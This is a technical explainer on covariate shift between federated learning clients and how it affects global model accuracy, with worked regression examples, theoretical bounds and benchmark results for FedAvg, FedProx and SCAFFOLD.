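# Covariate shift between federated clients and the accuracy of the global model

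## Federated training and the meaning of covariate shift

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the parties that collected them. Hospitals often cannot share patient records with one another, and few phone users want their messages on a company's server. Each party, called a client, trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting update to a server. The server combines the updates into a global model and sends it back to the clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the approach and introduced its best-known algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*.

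Federated clients rarely have similar data. For example, one hospital may treat mostly children and another mostly pensioners. The global model may then perform poorly on the data used to evaluate it. How this problem arises depends on what FedAvg minimises and which distributions we compare.

### One round of federated averaging

A model is a function with adjustable parameters $w$. A loss $\ell(w; x, y)$ measures how far the model's prediction for an input $x$ is from the true label $y$. Training lowers the average loss in many small steps, each in the direction opposite the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Suppose there are $K$ clients, with $n_k$ examples at client $k$ and $N$ examples in total. One round of FedAvg runs as follows.

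1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current parameters.
2. Each chosen client divides its examples into small batches and takes one gradient step per batch, going through its data once or several times.
3. Each client sends its new parameters back. The examples themselves stay where they are.
4. The server averages the returned parameters, giving each client a weight proportional to its number of examples, and starts the next round from the average.

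A client can take many training steps before it sends its update to the server. With 600 examples, batches of 50 and 20 passes through the data, it takes 240 steps.

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks can produce a useful model if both networks start training from the same parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images. When the networks started from different random parameters, their average was a bad model. When they started from the same parameters, the average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. FedAvg relies on this by starting every client in a round from the same parameters. But both sets of images came from the same distribution, so the experiment provides little evidence about clients whose data distributions differ.

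The quantity that FedAvg tries to minimise is a weighted sum of the clients' own average losses:

$$L(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N} L_k(w), \qquad L_k(w) = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \in \text{client } k} \ell(w; x_i, y_i).$$

Put the second expression into the first and $n_k$ cancels. What remains is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ell(w; x_i, y_i)$ over every example at every client, exactly the average loss one would compute if all the data sat in a single file. The same holds for distributions. If client $k$ draws its examples from a distribution $P_k$, the expected value of the objective is

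$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\, \mathbb{E}_{P_k}[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\bar P}[\ell], \qquad \bar P = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N} P_k,$$

because drawing from the mixture $\bar P$ amounts to picking a client with probability $n_k/N$ and then drawing one of its examples. $\bar P$ is the pooled distribution. Obeidi (2023), in *Global Layers*, points out that anyone who uses this objective has implicitly taken $\bar P$ as the distribution that matters. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, had made the assumption explicit in order to drop it, since the distribution on which people use the model may mix the clients in quite other proportions.

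If every client participates and takes a single gradient step on all its data, the server's average is exactly one gradient step on $L$. With more local steps, each client moves towards its own optimum before the server averages, and the averaged model can miss the minimum of $L$. Researchers call this error client drift.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factorises in two ways, $p(x,y) = p(y|x)\,p(x) = p(x|y)\,p(y)$, and shifts are usually named by which factor changes and which stays fixed.

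Covariate shift is a difference in the distribution of inputs (which statisticians call covariates), $p(x)$, while the distribution of the label given the input, $p(y|x)$, stays the same. The term goes back to *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000), which was motivated by sample surveys and designed experiments, where the observed inputs follow a different distribution from those in the whole population. *A Comprehensive Survey of Federated Transfer Learning* (2024) gives the example of two hospitals, where patients at hospital A have a higher average body mass index than patients at hospital B. This is covariate shift if a given body mass index carries the same risk of diabetes at both hospitals.

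Label shift is a difference in how common each label is, $p(y)$, while $p(x|y)$ stays the same. A disease may be rarer in one region than in another but look the same on scans from both. Concept shift is a difference in $p(y|x)$, so that the same input should get different labels in different places. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes an international project whose centres use slightly different grading scales, so the same image would get different grades at different centres.

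Kairouz and colleagues, in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (first posted in 2019), applied this classification to federated learning by comparing clients with one another rather than training data with test data, as earlier work had. They also explain that covariate shift looks like the benign case because all clients share one $p(y|x)$, which gives a single global model one right answer to learn. Under concept shift, there may be no such answer. In Obeidi's example, two clients have exactly opposite labels, so a model trained on their pooled data learns only to guess at random. Covariate shift still does harm when the model is too simple to express the true relation, or when the training data are sparse in the region that matters.

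The definitions are harder to apply than they look. Suppose that at two hospitals, a shadow appears on the chest films of 90% of patients with a disease and 10% of patients without it. At the first hospital 1% of patients have the disease, and at the second 20% do. This is pure label shift. But the shadow appears on 10.8% of films at the first hospital and 26% at the second, so $p(x)$ differs. A patient with the shadow has the disease with probability 8% at the first and 69% at the second, so $p(y|x)$ differs too. Someone who compared only the films might well report covariate shift, though its defining assumption fails badly. Benchmarks often use the term "feature skew" based on this kind of evidence.

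Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, reserve the term covariate shift for problems in which the input causally determines the label. They note that in diagnosis the label usually determines the input, since the disease produces the symptoms. Their restriction is stricter than the mathematics requires, but it is a fair guide to when $p(y|x)$ should stay the same. Castro and colleagues apply the distinction to medical imaging. A biopsy result identifies the cause of a skin lesion's appearance, whereas a radiologist who outlines a tumour by eye is responding to the image. Covariate shift is therefore a natural assumption for the outlines and a more doubtful one for much of diagnosis.

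Researchers disagree about whether to classify differences between scanners as covariate shift. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026) count them as a common source of it in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*. Castro and colleagues classify them separately as acquisition shift, a change in how the same anatomy appears in the image. The separate category seems safer because scanner differences can change $p(y|x)$. If healthy tissue on one scanner is as bright as a lesion on another, identical pixels need different labels.

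Usage has not settled either. Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected published definitions of covariate shift and found one in which $p(y|x)$ changes, although the term usually means that it stays the same. *FedBN* (2021), which proposes a method for clients with dissimilar images, uses "feature shift" for both covariate shift and changes in $p(x|y)$. In *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (2024), Jimenez, Solans and colleagues still found no consensus on how to classify differences between clients.

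Real clients would be hard to classify, because a single cause tends to change several factors at once. Castro and colleagues imagine a model trained on research scans, mostly of older patients in a high-resolution 3-tesla machine, and then used by a clinic with a conventional 1.5-tesla scanner. The images differ in quality, and the patients differ in age, which affects the size and appearance of the brain and how common each type of tumour is. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) provides a real example, in which skin photographs from US clinics differed from a set taken in Australia and New Zealand in camera, population, disease prevalence and season. Kairouz and colleagues expect most real federated datasets to contain such mixtures, but note that most experiments with artificial clients had varied only the labels.

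### Three mismatches

A shift is a difference between two distributions, and papers on federated learning are often vague about which two. Suppose hospitals A and B differ only in their patients' ages, with 10% of A's patients and 90% of B's over 65. The model takes age as an input, and the relation between inputs and diagnosis is the same at both hospitals.

The difference between A and B is inter-client shift, which is what most authors mean when they call federated data "non-IID" (not independent and identically distributed). Intra-client shift is a difference between a single client's training and test data. Hospital A would show it if it trained on old records and had since opened a geriatric ward. Ramezani-Kebrya, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning under Covariate Shifts with Generalization Guarantees*, treat both kinds together and observe that earlier federated work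 mainly assumes there is no intra-client shift. The remaining mismatch is between the pooled distribution and the target distribution, on which the global model will be judged. Whether $L$ is the right objective to minimise depends on this mismatch.

Each of these can occur without the others. Let A and B hold equal amounts of data, so that half of the pooled patients are over 65, and let the target be the population of a region where half of all patients are also over 65. The pooled distribution then equals the target, even though the two hospitals have very different age distributions. Suppose instead that B is just like A. There is now no inter-client shift to hinder FedAvg, but only 10% of the pooled patients are over 65, against 50% in the target, so training fits the model to the wrong population.

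The amount of data each client holds also affects the pooled distribution. If hospital A in the original pair has nine times as much data as B, the pooled share of patients over 65 falls to 18%, while a target that counts the two hospitals equally still has 50%. This gap comes only from the weights, because the mix of patients at each hospital is unchanged. Intra-client shifts can cancel out in the pool. If A and B hold equal amounts of data and exchange their patient populations after training, the patients at each hospital change drastically but the pooled distribution stays the same.

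Inter-client shift and a gap between the pooled client data and the target distribution call for different remedies. Inter-client shift makes optimisation harder, and a better way of averaging may help. The gap between pool and target would remain even if the optimiser were perfect and the hospitals combined all their records in one dataset. *Beyond Non-IID* (2026) makes the broader point that minimising the clients' aggregate loss does not generally minimise the loss on a target distribution that differs from theirs.

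### Where the target distribution comes from

The target distribution is often chosen for convenience. The easiest method is to hold out perhaps a fifth of every client's data and test on that. If the server weights the clients' scores by their amounts of data, the target equals the pooled distribution by construction, so the test cannot reveal a mismatch between the two. Weighting all clients equally gives a different mixture and so a different target.

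The target may also be a single client, such as a hospital that joined to get a better model for its own patients. *Beyond Non-IID* describes a related setting, where a "learner" holds a small sample from its target distribution and cannot see the clients' data. The target may also be a fixed validation set, such as one from a public benchmark. *Efficient Learning Under Density Shift in Incremental Settings Using Cramér-Rao-Based Regularization* (2025) considers this case, where the inputs change between training batches or clients while the validation distribution stays fixed.

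Finally, the target may be a site that took no part in training. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023) calls this "out-client shift". It can arise because, as Kairouz and colleagues mention, training may need more memory than running the finished model, so the phones that train the model can differ from those that use it. Phones also tend to train at night, while they charge, so which phones supply data at a given hour depends on their time zone.

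The choice of target can greatly change a model's score. Suppose that at both hospitals the global model correctly diagnoses 95% of patients under 65 and 70% of older ones, and that A again has nine times as much data as B.

| Target distribution | Patients over 65 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A alone | 10% | 92.5% |
| Held-out data from both, weighted by amount | 18% | 90.5% |
| Both hospitals, counted equally | 50% | 82.5% |
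| Hospital B alone | 90% | 72.5% |

A report that quoted only the held-out figure would be accurate, and of little use to hospital B.

In *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021) measured two losses of performance. The out-of-sample gap is the loss on new data from clients that took part in training, and the participation gap is the further loss on clients that did not. To measure them separately, they held out some clients entirely and some examples from each remaining client. They found significant participation gaps on all six of their tasks, four in image classification and two in text prediction. According to *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025), most theoretical work on how federated models generalise has nonetheless focused on the out-of-sample gap.

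In experiments on handwritten digits, Yuan and colleagues found that the participation gap depended on how they built the artificial clients. The gap was clear when each client was one writer. There was no significant gap when they gave each client a different mix of digits, even though the labels then varied more from client to client. Their framework also treats known and unknown clients as draws from one population, so the gap should close as more clients join. That assumption is plausible for phones but much less so for a hospital in another country with its own scanners and referral habits. The usual safeguard of checking the model's score may also be unavailable there because, as Castro and colleagues point out, images that arrive after deployment come without confirmed diagnoses.

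## A regression with two clients, worked by hand

A constructed example can separate exactly how much of a global model's error comes from the model itself, the choice of target and the averaging, which is hard to do on real data. Each input $x$ has the label $y = x^2$, with no noise. The model is a straight line, $f(x) = a + bx$, trained to minimise the mean squared error. It is misspecified, meaning that no choice of $a$ and $b$ reproduces the true relation. Inputs follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and only its mean differs between clients. The relation between input and label is the same everywhere, so this is pure covariate shift. For now each client has unlimited data, so there is no sampling error.

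### How the error grows with the shift

Suppose the training inputs have mean $m$, and write $x = m + z$, where $z$ is a standard normal variable. Then

$$x^2 = (m^2 + 1 + 2mz) + (z^2 - 1).$$

The first bracket is a straight line. The remainder, $z^2 - 1$, has mean zero and is uncorrelated with $z$, so changing the intercept or slope cannot reduce it. The best line is therefore $m^2 + 1 + 2mz$, or $2mx + 1 - m^2$ in terms of $x$, and its error at each point is $z^2 - 1$.

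Now test the same line on inputs whose mean is $m + d$. These have $z = d + u$ with $u$ standard normal, and the error at each point becomes

$$z^2 - 1 = d^2 + 2du + (u^2 - 1).$$

The three terms are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add up to $d^4 + 4d^2 + 2$. The $d^4$ appears because the line now lies below the parabola by $d^2$ on average, and the $4d^2$ because the parabola is steeper than the line at the new mean. The 2 comes from the curvature, which a line misses wherever it is fitted.

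The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a common measure of how far apart two distributions are. It is the average, under one of them, of the logarithm of the ratio of their densities. For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means $d$ apart, it equals $d^2/2$. The squared error is therefore $2 + 8\,\mathrm{KL} + 4\,\mathrm{KL}^2$.

| Shift $d$ | KL divergence | Curvature | Wrong slope | Wrong level | Squared error |
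|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 16 | 34 |

The formula gives exact errors, but only for this parabola and this model. If the truth were $y = 10x^2$, every error would be a hundred times as large at the same KL divergence. If it were $y = 3x$, the line would fit perfectly and the error would be zero at any shift. We therefore cannot predict the error from a distance between input distributions unless we also know where the model goes wrong.

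### Two clients, judged on one of them

Let clients A and B hold equal amounts of data, with input means of $-1$ and $+1$ respectively, and let B's distribution be the target. The best line for A is $y = -2x$, and the best line for B is $y = 2x$. A's line has an error of 34 on B's data, while B's own line has an error of 2.

The pooled distribution is an even mixture of the two and is symmetric about zero, so the best line for it is flat, at the average label of 2. On B, the average of $x^2$ is 2 and the average of $x^4$ is 10, so the flat line $y = 2$ has an error of $10 - 4 \times 2 + 4 = 6$.

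FedAvg may not find that line. Suppose each client trains until it reaches its own best line before the server averages. Both intercepts are zero and the slopes cancel, so the global model is $y = 0$. This model is poor for either client, since no label is negative. On B its error is the average of $x^4$, which is 10.

| Model | Line | Squared error on B | Cause of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
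| Best line for B | $y = 2x$ | 2 | misspecification |
| Best line for the pool | $y = 2$ | 6 | pool differs from target |
| Average of the two local optima | $y = 0$ | 10 | client drift |

Only the step from 6 to 10 comes from the way FedAvg combines the clients' models. The step from 2 to 6 would occur without federated training, since ordinary training on the combined data also gives $y = 2$. Minimax training, which minimises the error on the worst mixture of A and B, gives the same line by symmetry.

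### Correcting client drift

*SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) explains that last step. The global model moves toward the average of the clients' optima, which can differ from the optimum of the average loss. The paper shows that the drift persists even when every client takes part and computes its gradients on all its data.

For squared error one can see exactly what plain averaging leaves out. The pooled optimum is also an average of the local optima, but one weighted by the curvature of each client's loss:

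$$w_{\text{pool}} = (H_A + H_B)^{-1}(H_A w_A + H_B w_B), \qquad H_k = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & m_k \\ m_k & 1 + m_k^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $w_k$ holds the intercept and slope of client $k$'s best line, $m_k$ is the mean of its inputs, and $H_k$ is the curvature up to a constant factor. With the example's numbers, the formula gives the correct intercept of 2 and slope of 0. The curvature depends only on the inputs, so covariate shift makes it differ between clients, while misspecification makes the local optima differ. In a least-squares problem, drift leaves a lasting error only if both the curvatures and the local optima differ.

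Real clients usually stop well short of their own optima. Suppose A and B each take a fixed number of full-data gradient steps of size 0.05 per round, and the rounds continue until the global model stops changing.

| Local steps per round | Final global model | Squared error on B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $y = 2$ | 6 |
| 2 | $y = 1.89$ | 6.01 |
| 10 | $y = 1.13$ | 6.75 |
| 100 | $y = 0.02$ | 9.93 |

More rounds would not improve any of these figures, because each is already the limit. In *FedSplit*, Pathak and Wainwright (2020) derived such limits for least-squares problems in general and showed that with more than one local step they usually differ from the pooled optimum. According to *An Operator Splitting View of Federated Learning* (2021), the limit depends mainly on the step size multiplied by the number of local steps beyond the first. When this product is small, the final line in the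 example falls below $y = 2$ by about twice the product. Smaller steps would therefore lower the error but require more rounds of communication, which local training is meant to reduce.

FedProx, which Li, Sahu and colleagues (2018), in *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks*, introduced, holds the clients back with a penalty. In round $t$, client $k$ approximately minimises

$$L_k(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert w - w^t \rVert^2,$$

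where $w^t$ is the global model it has just received. The larger $\mu$ is, the less a client gains by moving away from that model. Setting $\mu = 0$ and using ordinary gradient steps gives FedAvg back. If A and B minimise this objective exactly in every round, the global model settles at the flat line $y = 2\mu/(\mu+2)$, with an error on B of

$$6 + \frac{16}{(\mu+2)^2}.$$

The error is 10 at $\mu = 0$, 7 at $\mu = 2$ and 6.16 at $\mu = 8$. It approaches 6 as $\mu$ grows but never reaches it. A larger $\mu$ also slows progress. Each round closes about 17% of the remaining distance to the limit at $\mu = 8$, but only 2% at $\mu = 98$. The penalty reduces drift without removing its cause, and Pathak and Wainwright show that this holds generally unless the clients share an optimum.

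SCAFFOLD, short for stochastic controlled averaging, corrects the direction of each step instead. The method of Karimireddy and colleagues works as follows.

1. Each client keeps a vector $c_k$, called a control variate, which estimates its own gradient. The server keeps the average of these vectors, $c$.
2. The server sends out both the global model and $c$.
3. In every local step the client replaces its gradient $\nabla L_k(w)$ with $\nabla L_k(w) - c_k + c$. This removes what is peculiar to the client and adds the average of all clients.
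4. At the end of the round the client updates $c_k$ from the gradients it has just computed, and sends the changes in its model and in $c_k$ to the server.

At the pooled optimum $y = 2$, the gradient of the loss in the slope is $+4$ for client A and $-4$ for client B, and the gradient in the intercept is zero for both. Under FedAvg, A tilts the line one way and B the other, and after the first step the two movements no longer cancel exactly. If the control variates equal these gradients, their average is zero and the corrected gradient vanishes at $y = 2$ for both clients, so neither moves. *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025) defines the ideal control variate by this property, and the algorithm has to learn it over the rounds. With small enough steps, SCAFFOLD converges to the pooled optimum, where the error on B is 6. It also adds a second vector as long as the model to each message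 and requires clients to store their control variates between rounds.

Karimireddy and colleagues compared the methods on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, with 100 clients, a fifth of which took part in each round. They sorted the data by label before dividing it, so the clients differed mainly in their labels. The experiment therefore shows drift in general rather than drift under covariate shift. The table gives the number of rounds logistic regression needed to reach 50% test accuracy.

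| Local passes per round | FedAvg | FedProx, $\mu = 1$ | SCAFFOLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 258 | over 1,000 | 77 |
| 5 | 428 | over 1,000 | 152 |
| 10 | 711 | over 1,000 | 286 |
| 20 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | 266 |

A method that took one full-data step per round needed 317 rounds, so FedAvg with five or more passes was slower than not training locally at all. This slowdown depended heavily on how completely the data were sorted. When each client received 10% of its data at random, FedAvg with 20 passes needed only 18 rounds.

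FedProx does badly here, but Li and colleagues report that it raised test accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points over FedAvg in highly heterogeneous networks. The two results are compatible. Part of the gain may come from FedProx accepting partly finished work from slow devices, which FedAvg discards. Karimireddy and colleagues also fixed $\mu$ at 1 and acknowledge that tuning it could help.

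For the two clients, these corrections can bring the error from 10 towards 6 but not below it, because they move the model towards the pooled optimum, which has an error of 6. Removing drift may even increase the error on the target. If B held 90% of the data, the pooled optimum would have an error of 2.73 on B, while the average of the local optima, weighted by amount of data, would have an error of 2.32. The average does better here because drift, though an error relative to the pooled objective, happens to push the model towards the larger client. If A held 90% instead, the pooled optimum would have an error of 16.6 on B and the weighted average 27.9, so correction would help a great deal.

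### Adding the missing term

Adding a quadratic term gives the model $f(x) = a + bx + cx^2$, which contains the true relation at $a = b = 0$ and $c = 1$. These parameters are optimal for A, for B and for any mixture of the two. The best model for B therefore has no error, the pooled optimum is the same model, and averaging two copies of it changes nothing. The extra parameter has removed all three errors, although the input distributions have not changed. Pathak and Wainwright find that FedAvg and FedProx converge correctly under the same condition, a shared optimum, but consider it unrealistic in practice.

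With finite data, the straight line does slightly worse than the table suggests, even without noise. A line fitted to $n$ examples from B has an expected error on B of about $2 + 12/n$, because the part of the parabola that the line cannot follow acts like noise in the fit. In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) derive a general formula for linear models that splits the variance of the fitted parameters into a part from misspecification and a part from noise. The correct quadratic model avoids this problem as long as the labels are exact, because any three distinct inputs determine it, even if all three come from A.

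Noise makes the location of the data matter again. Suppose A and B hold $n/2$ examples each, with labels $y = x^2 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$. For large $n$, the quadratic model's expected squared distance from the true curve on B is as follows.

| Training of the quadratic model | Error on B |
|---|---|
| A's data alone | $46\,\sigma^2/n$ |
| Average of two models fitted separately | $13\,\sigma^2/n$ |
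| B's data alone | $6\,\sigma^2/n$ |
| Pooled data | $3\,\sigma^2/n$ |

A's data constrain the curve poorly at B's end of the axis, so a model trained only on A's data must extrapolate there. A model trained on the pooled data does twice as well as one trained on B's data alone, so A's examples help B despite the shift. Training the two models completely separately and averaging them once does worse than training on B's data alone, because noise has moved the two local optima apart and client drift has returned.

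A simulation by Pathak and Wainwright shows the same effect without covariate shift. They gave 25 clients 500 noisy examples each, with all inputs drawn from the same distribution, and fitted a linear model of the correct form. With ten or a hundred local steps per round, the global model still fell short of the pooled optimum. But all the errors in the table shrink in proportion to $1/n$. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the largest is 0.046, whereas the straight line's errors of 2, 6 and 10 would remain with any amount of data.

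### Results for correct and misspecified models

The contrast between the line and the quadratic model is an instance of the main result in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. In the limit of large samples, a misspecified model predicts best when each training example is weighted by its density ratio (the input's target density divided by its training density), while a correctly specified model predicts best with no weights. For moderate samples, the best choice lies between the two. The result identifies the best estimator but does not predict how large the error will be.

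The density ratio from A to B is $e^{2x}$. With unlimited data, A could weight its examples by this ratio and obtain $y = 2x$, B's own best line, so weighting can reduce the error from 34 to 2 but no lower. The ratio has no upper limit. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this difficulty. The quadratic model needs no weights, and applying the ratio to it would multiply the noise error from A's data by $e^4$, or about 55.

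For correctly specified models the theory goes further. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, study maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. With normally distributed noise this is ordinary least squares. Their result uses the Fisher information matrix, the expected outer product of the gradients of the log-likelihood, which shows how sensitive the predictions are to each parameter. Let $I_S$ be this matrix under the training distribution and $I_T$ under the target distribution. With high probability, the excess loss on the target is at most a constant times

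$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(I_T I_S^{-1})}{n},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor. The inverse of $I_S$ describes how uncertain the training data leave each parameter, and $I_T$ describes how much that uncertainty matters on the target. For the quadratic model trained on A and tested on B the trace is 23, and with $n/2$ examples this gives the $46\,\sigma^2/n$ in the table.

Ge and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form for every method, including methods that weight the data. Together the two bounds establish, up to a constant, how the unavoidable error scales with the shift and the sample size. The table's coefficients predict the error itself, but only for this regression and for large $n$.

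The trace can change little under a shift. In linear regression with $p$ independent inputs of variance 1 and no intercept, moving the input mean from zero to a vector $v$ raises the trace from $p$ to $p + \lVert v \rVert^2$. With 100 inputs and a shift of length 2, the trace rises from 100 to 104, so the bound grows by only 4%.

How far this applies to neural networks is uncertain. Ge and colleagues argue that large models are expressive enough to be approximately well specified, which supports unweighted training. But the theorem also requires an invertible Fisher information matrix and a unique best fit, and large networks usually have neither. Ge and colleagues also cite a proof that unweighted training can be suboptimal for kernel methods, a flexible class of models without a fixed number of parameters.

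### The Ben-David bound

The best-known general result does not assume a correct model, or even that the relation between input and label stays the same. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider classifiers that assign one of two labels. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every classifier $h$ in a class $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2v\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda.$$

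- $\epsilon_T(h)$ and $\epsilon_S(h)$ are the error rates of $h$ on the target and the training distribution.
- $\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ measures the distance between the two sets of inputs. For any two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$, one can compare how often they disagree on each set. The distance is twice the largest difference that any pair produces.
- The square root allows for estimating that distance from $m'$ unlabelled examples of each distribution. The number $v$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class is.
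- $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of training error and target error that a single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve. It is large if the class is too simple for both distributions together or if the labels follow different rules.

The true error may be far below this upper bound because the distance depends on the worst pair of classifiers, regardless of which classifier training produces. For example, suppose A and B have the same inputs as before, but the label is 1 when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise, and $\mathcal{H}$ contains all rules that compare $x$ with a threshold. A learner that finds the right threshold on A makes no errors on B. Here $\lambda$ is also zero, but half the distance is 0.68, so even with unlimited data the bound guarantees only that the error on B is at most 68%.

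The remaining terms are also hard to use. Computing $\lambda$ requires target labels, which are often missing. The square root can be very large. For a linear classifier with 1,600 word features, 5,000 unlabelled texts from each source and $\delta = 0.05$, it is about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Ben-David and colleagues ran an experiment of about this size and say they had too little data to get meaningful numbers from their bound.

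The straight-line example needs a bound for squared error. *Domain Adaptation* provides bounds for other loss functions using a "discrepancy distance", which compares how much two models differ under each distribution, as measured by that loss. If two lines have intercepts that differ by $\alpha$ and slopes that differ by $\beta$, their average squared difference is larger on B than on A by $4\alpha\beta$. This quantity has no maximum if the coefficients can take any value, so the bound then puts no limit on the error, which the direct calculation shows is exactly 34.

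Ben-David and colleagues extend their theory to training on several sources at once. If the learner weights each source by its share of the data, as FedAvg does, one version of the bound uses the distance from the pooled distribution to the target, not from each client to the target. But the theorem assumes that the learner finds the minimum of the weighted training error, so it doesn't account for client drift.

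The distance is more useful for ranking sources than for predicting errors. Ben-David and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise favourable Amazon reviews of one kind of product and tested them on reviews of clothing. They estimated each distance by training another classifier to tell the two kinds of review apart. Classifiers trained on reviews that were easier to tell from clothing reviews had higher error rates, as the theory suggests. But for books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of random guessing.

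## Controlled experiments: how much accuracy is lost at each level of shift

In the straight-line regression we could calculate every error because we knew the true relation and the input distributions. For a neural network that classifies photographs we know neither, so we have to measure the drop in accuracy by experiment. Jimenez and colleagues observe in their survey that few public datasets come from real federated clients, so researchers usually divide an ordinary dataset among simulated clients. This lets them choose the amount of shift, but the result also depends on how they produce the shift, and some of the usual methods may not produce covariate shift.

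### Noise, separate regions and handwriting

*Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (Li, Diao and colleagues, 2021) introduced NIID-Bench, an early benchmark that compared several kinds of difference between clients under the same conditions. By default, all ten clients take part in each of 50 rounds and go through their data ten times per round. The benchmark defines feature skew as a difference in $p(x)$ between clients with the same $p(y|x)$, and produces it in three ways.

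- **Noise.** Each client gets an equal random share of the data. Client $i$ of $N$ then adds Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma i/N$ to its inputs, so the last of ten clients has ten times the noise variance of the first.
- **FCUBE.** These synthetic data are points in a cube centred on the origin, and the label depends only on the side of the plane $x_1 = 0$ on which a point lies. The planes $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 0$ and $x_3 = 0$ cut the cube into eight smaller ones. Each of four clients gets two small cubes that lie opposite each other across the centre.
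- **Handwriting.** FEMNIST consists of handwritten digits grouped by writer. The benchmark assigns the writers to clients at random.

The table gives the test accuracy of FedAvg in per cent. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Data | Source of the skew | With skew | Without skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | noise | 68.9 | 70.4 |
| FCUBE | separate regions | 99.8 | 99.7 |
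| FEMNIST | different writers | 99.4 | 99.3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that feature skew has little effect on FedAvg's accuracy, while label skew can greatly reduce it, especially when each client holds only one class. However, FCUBE and FEMNIST, two of the datasets they used to test feature skew, are easier than they appear, so the results may understate its effect.

FCUBE is pure covariate shift, and its clients have no inputs in common. One client's points have coordinates that are either all positive or all negative. A linear classifier could separate that client's labels perfectly with the plane $x_1 + x_2 + x_3 = 0$, but this plane classifies only 71% of the whole cube correctly. The corresponding planes for the other clients have a minus sign before $x_2$, before $x_3$ or before both. If the server averages the four, the terms in $x_2$ and $x_3$ cancel and the correct plane $x_1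 = 0$ remains. Client drift is harmless here because FCUBE happens to be symmetric. In the regression with two clients, the same kind of cancellation removed the slopes and left a bad line.

In FEMNIST, each client holds about 34,000 digits by many writers, so most differences between writers average out within a client. Yuan and colleagues instead gave each client a single writer and found a clear loss of accuracy on writers who took no part in training.

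CIFAR-10 is the most informative of the three, and Li and colleagues also used it to compare FedAvg with other algorithms. One of these, FedNova, rescales each client's update by its number of local steps, so clients that take more steps do not dominate the average. To create label skew, they drew each client's share of every class from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random proportions with one parameter that sets how uneven they are.

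| Skew on CIFAR-10 | FedAvg | FedProx | SCAFFOLD | FedNova |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4 | 70.2 | 71.5 | 69.5 |
| Noise | 68.9 | 69.3 | 70.1 | 68.5 |
| Labels | 68.2 | 67.9 | 69.8 | 66.8 |
| Labels and noise | 66.1 | 64.8 | 67.8 | 65.9 |

This moderate label skew lowered FedAvg's accuracy by 2.2 points, and noise lowered it by 1.5. Together they lowered it by 4.3 points, slightly more than the sum. Li and colleagues suggest SCAFFOLD for clients with feature skew, and it was 1.2 points more accurate than FedAvg under noise. But it was also 1.1 points more accurate without any skew, so the comparison is weak evidence that SCAFFOLD corrects for the shift. SCAFFOLD also did badly when only 10 of 100 clients took part in each round, probably because most control variates were out of date. Karimireddy and colleagues had better results with a fifth of the clients taking part, but on an easier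 task.

### Accuracy by Hellinger distance

NIID-Bench compares kinds of skew more than degrees of it. Jimenez, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning*, varied the degree, which they measured by the Hellinger distance. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same categories, this is

$$H(p, q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\sqrt{\sum_j \left(\sqrt{p_j} - \sqrt{q_j}\right)^2}.$$

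The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no category in common. In the earlier example, 10% of patients at hospital A and 90% at hospital B are over 65. The square roots of 0.1 and 0.9 are 0.316 and 0.949, which differ by 0.632, and the square of this difference is 0.4. Both age groups contribute the same amount, so the sum is 0.8, half of it is 0.4, and the distance is $\sqrt{0.4} = 0.63$. Shares of 17% and 83% would give a distance of 0.5, and shares of 5% and 95% would give 0.75. A distance of 0.9 requires about 1% and 99%, so clients at the upper end of the scale have almost nothing in common.

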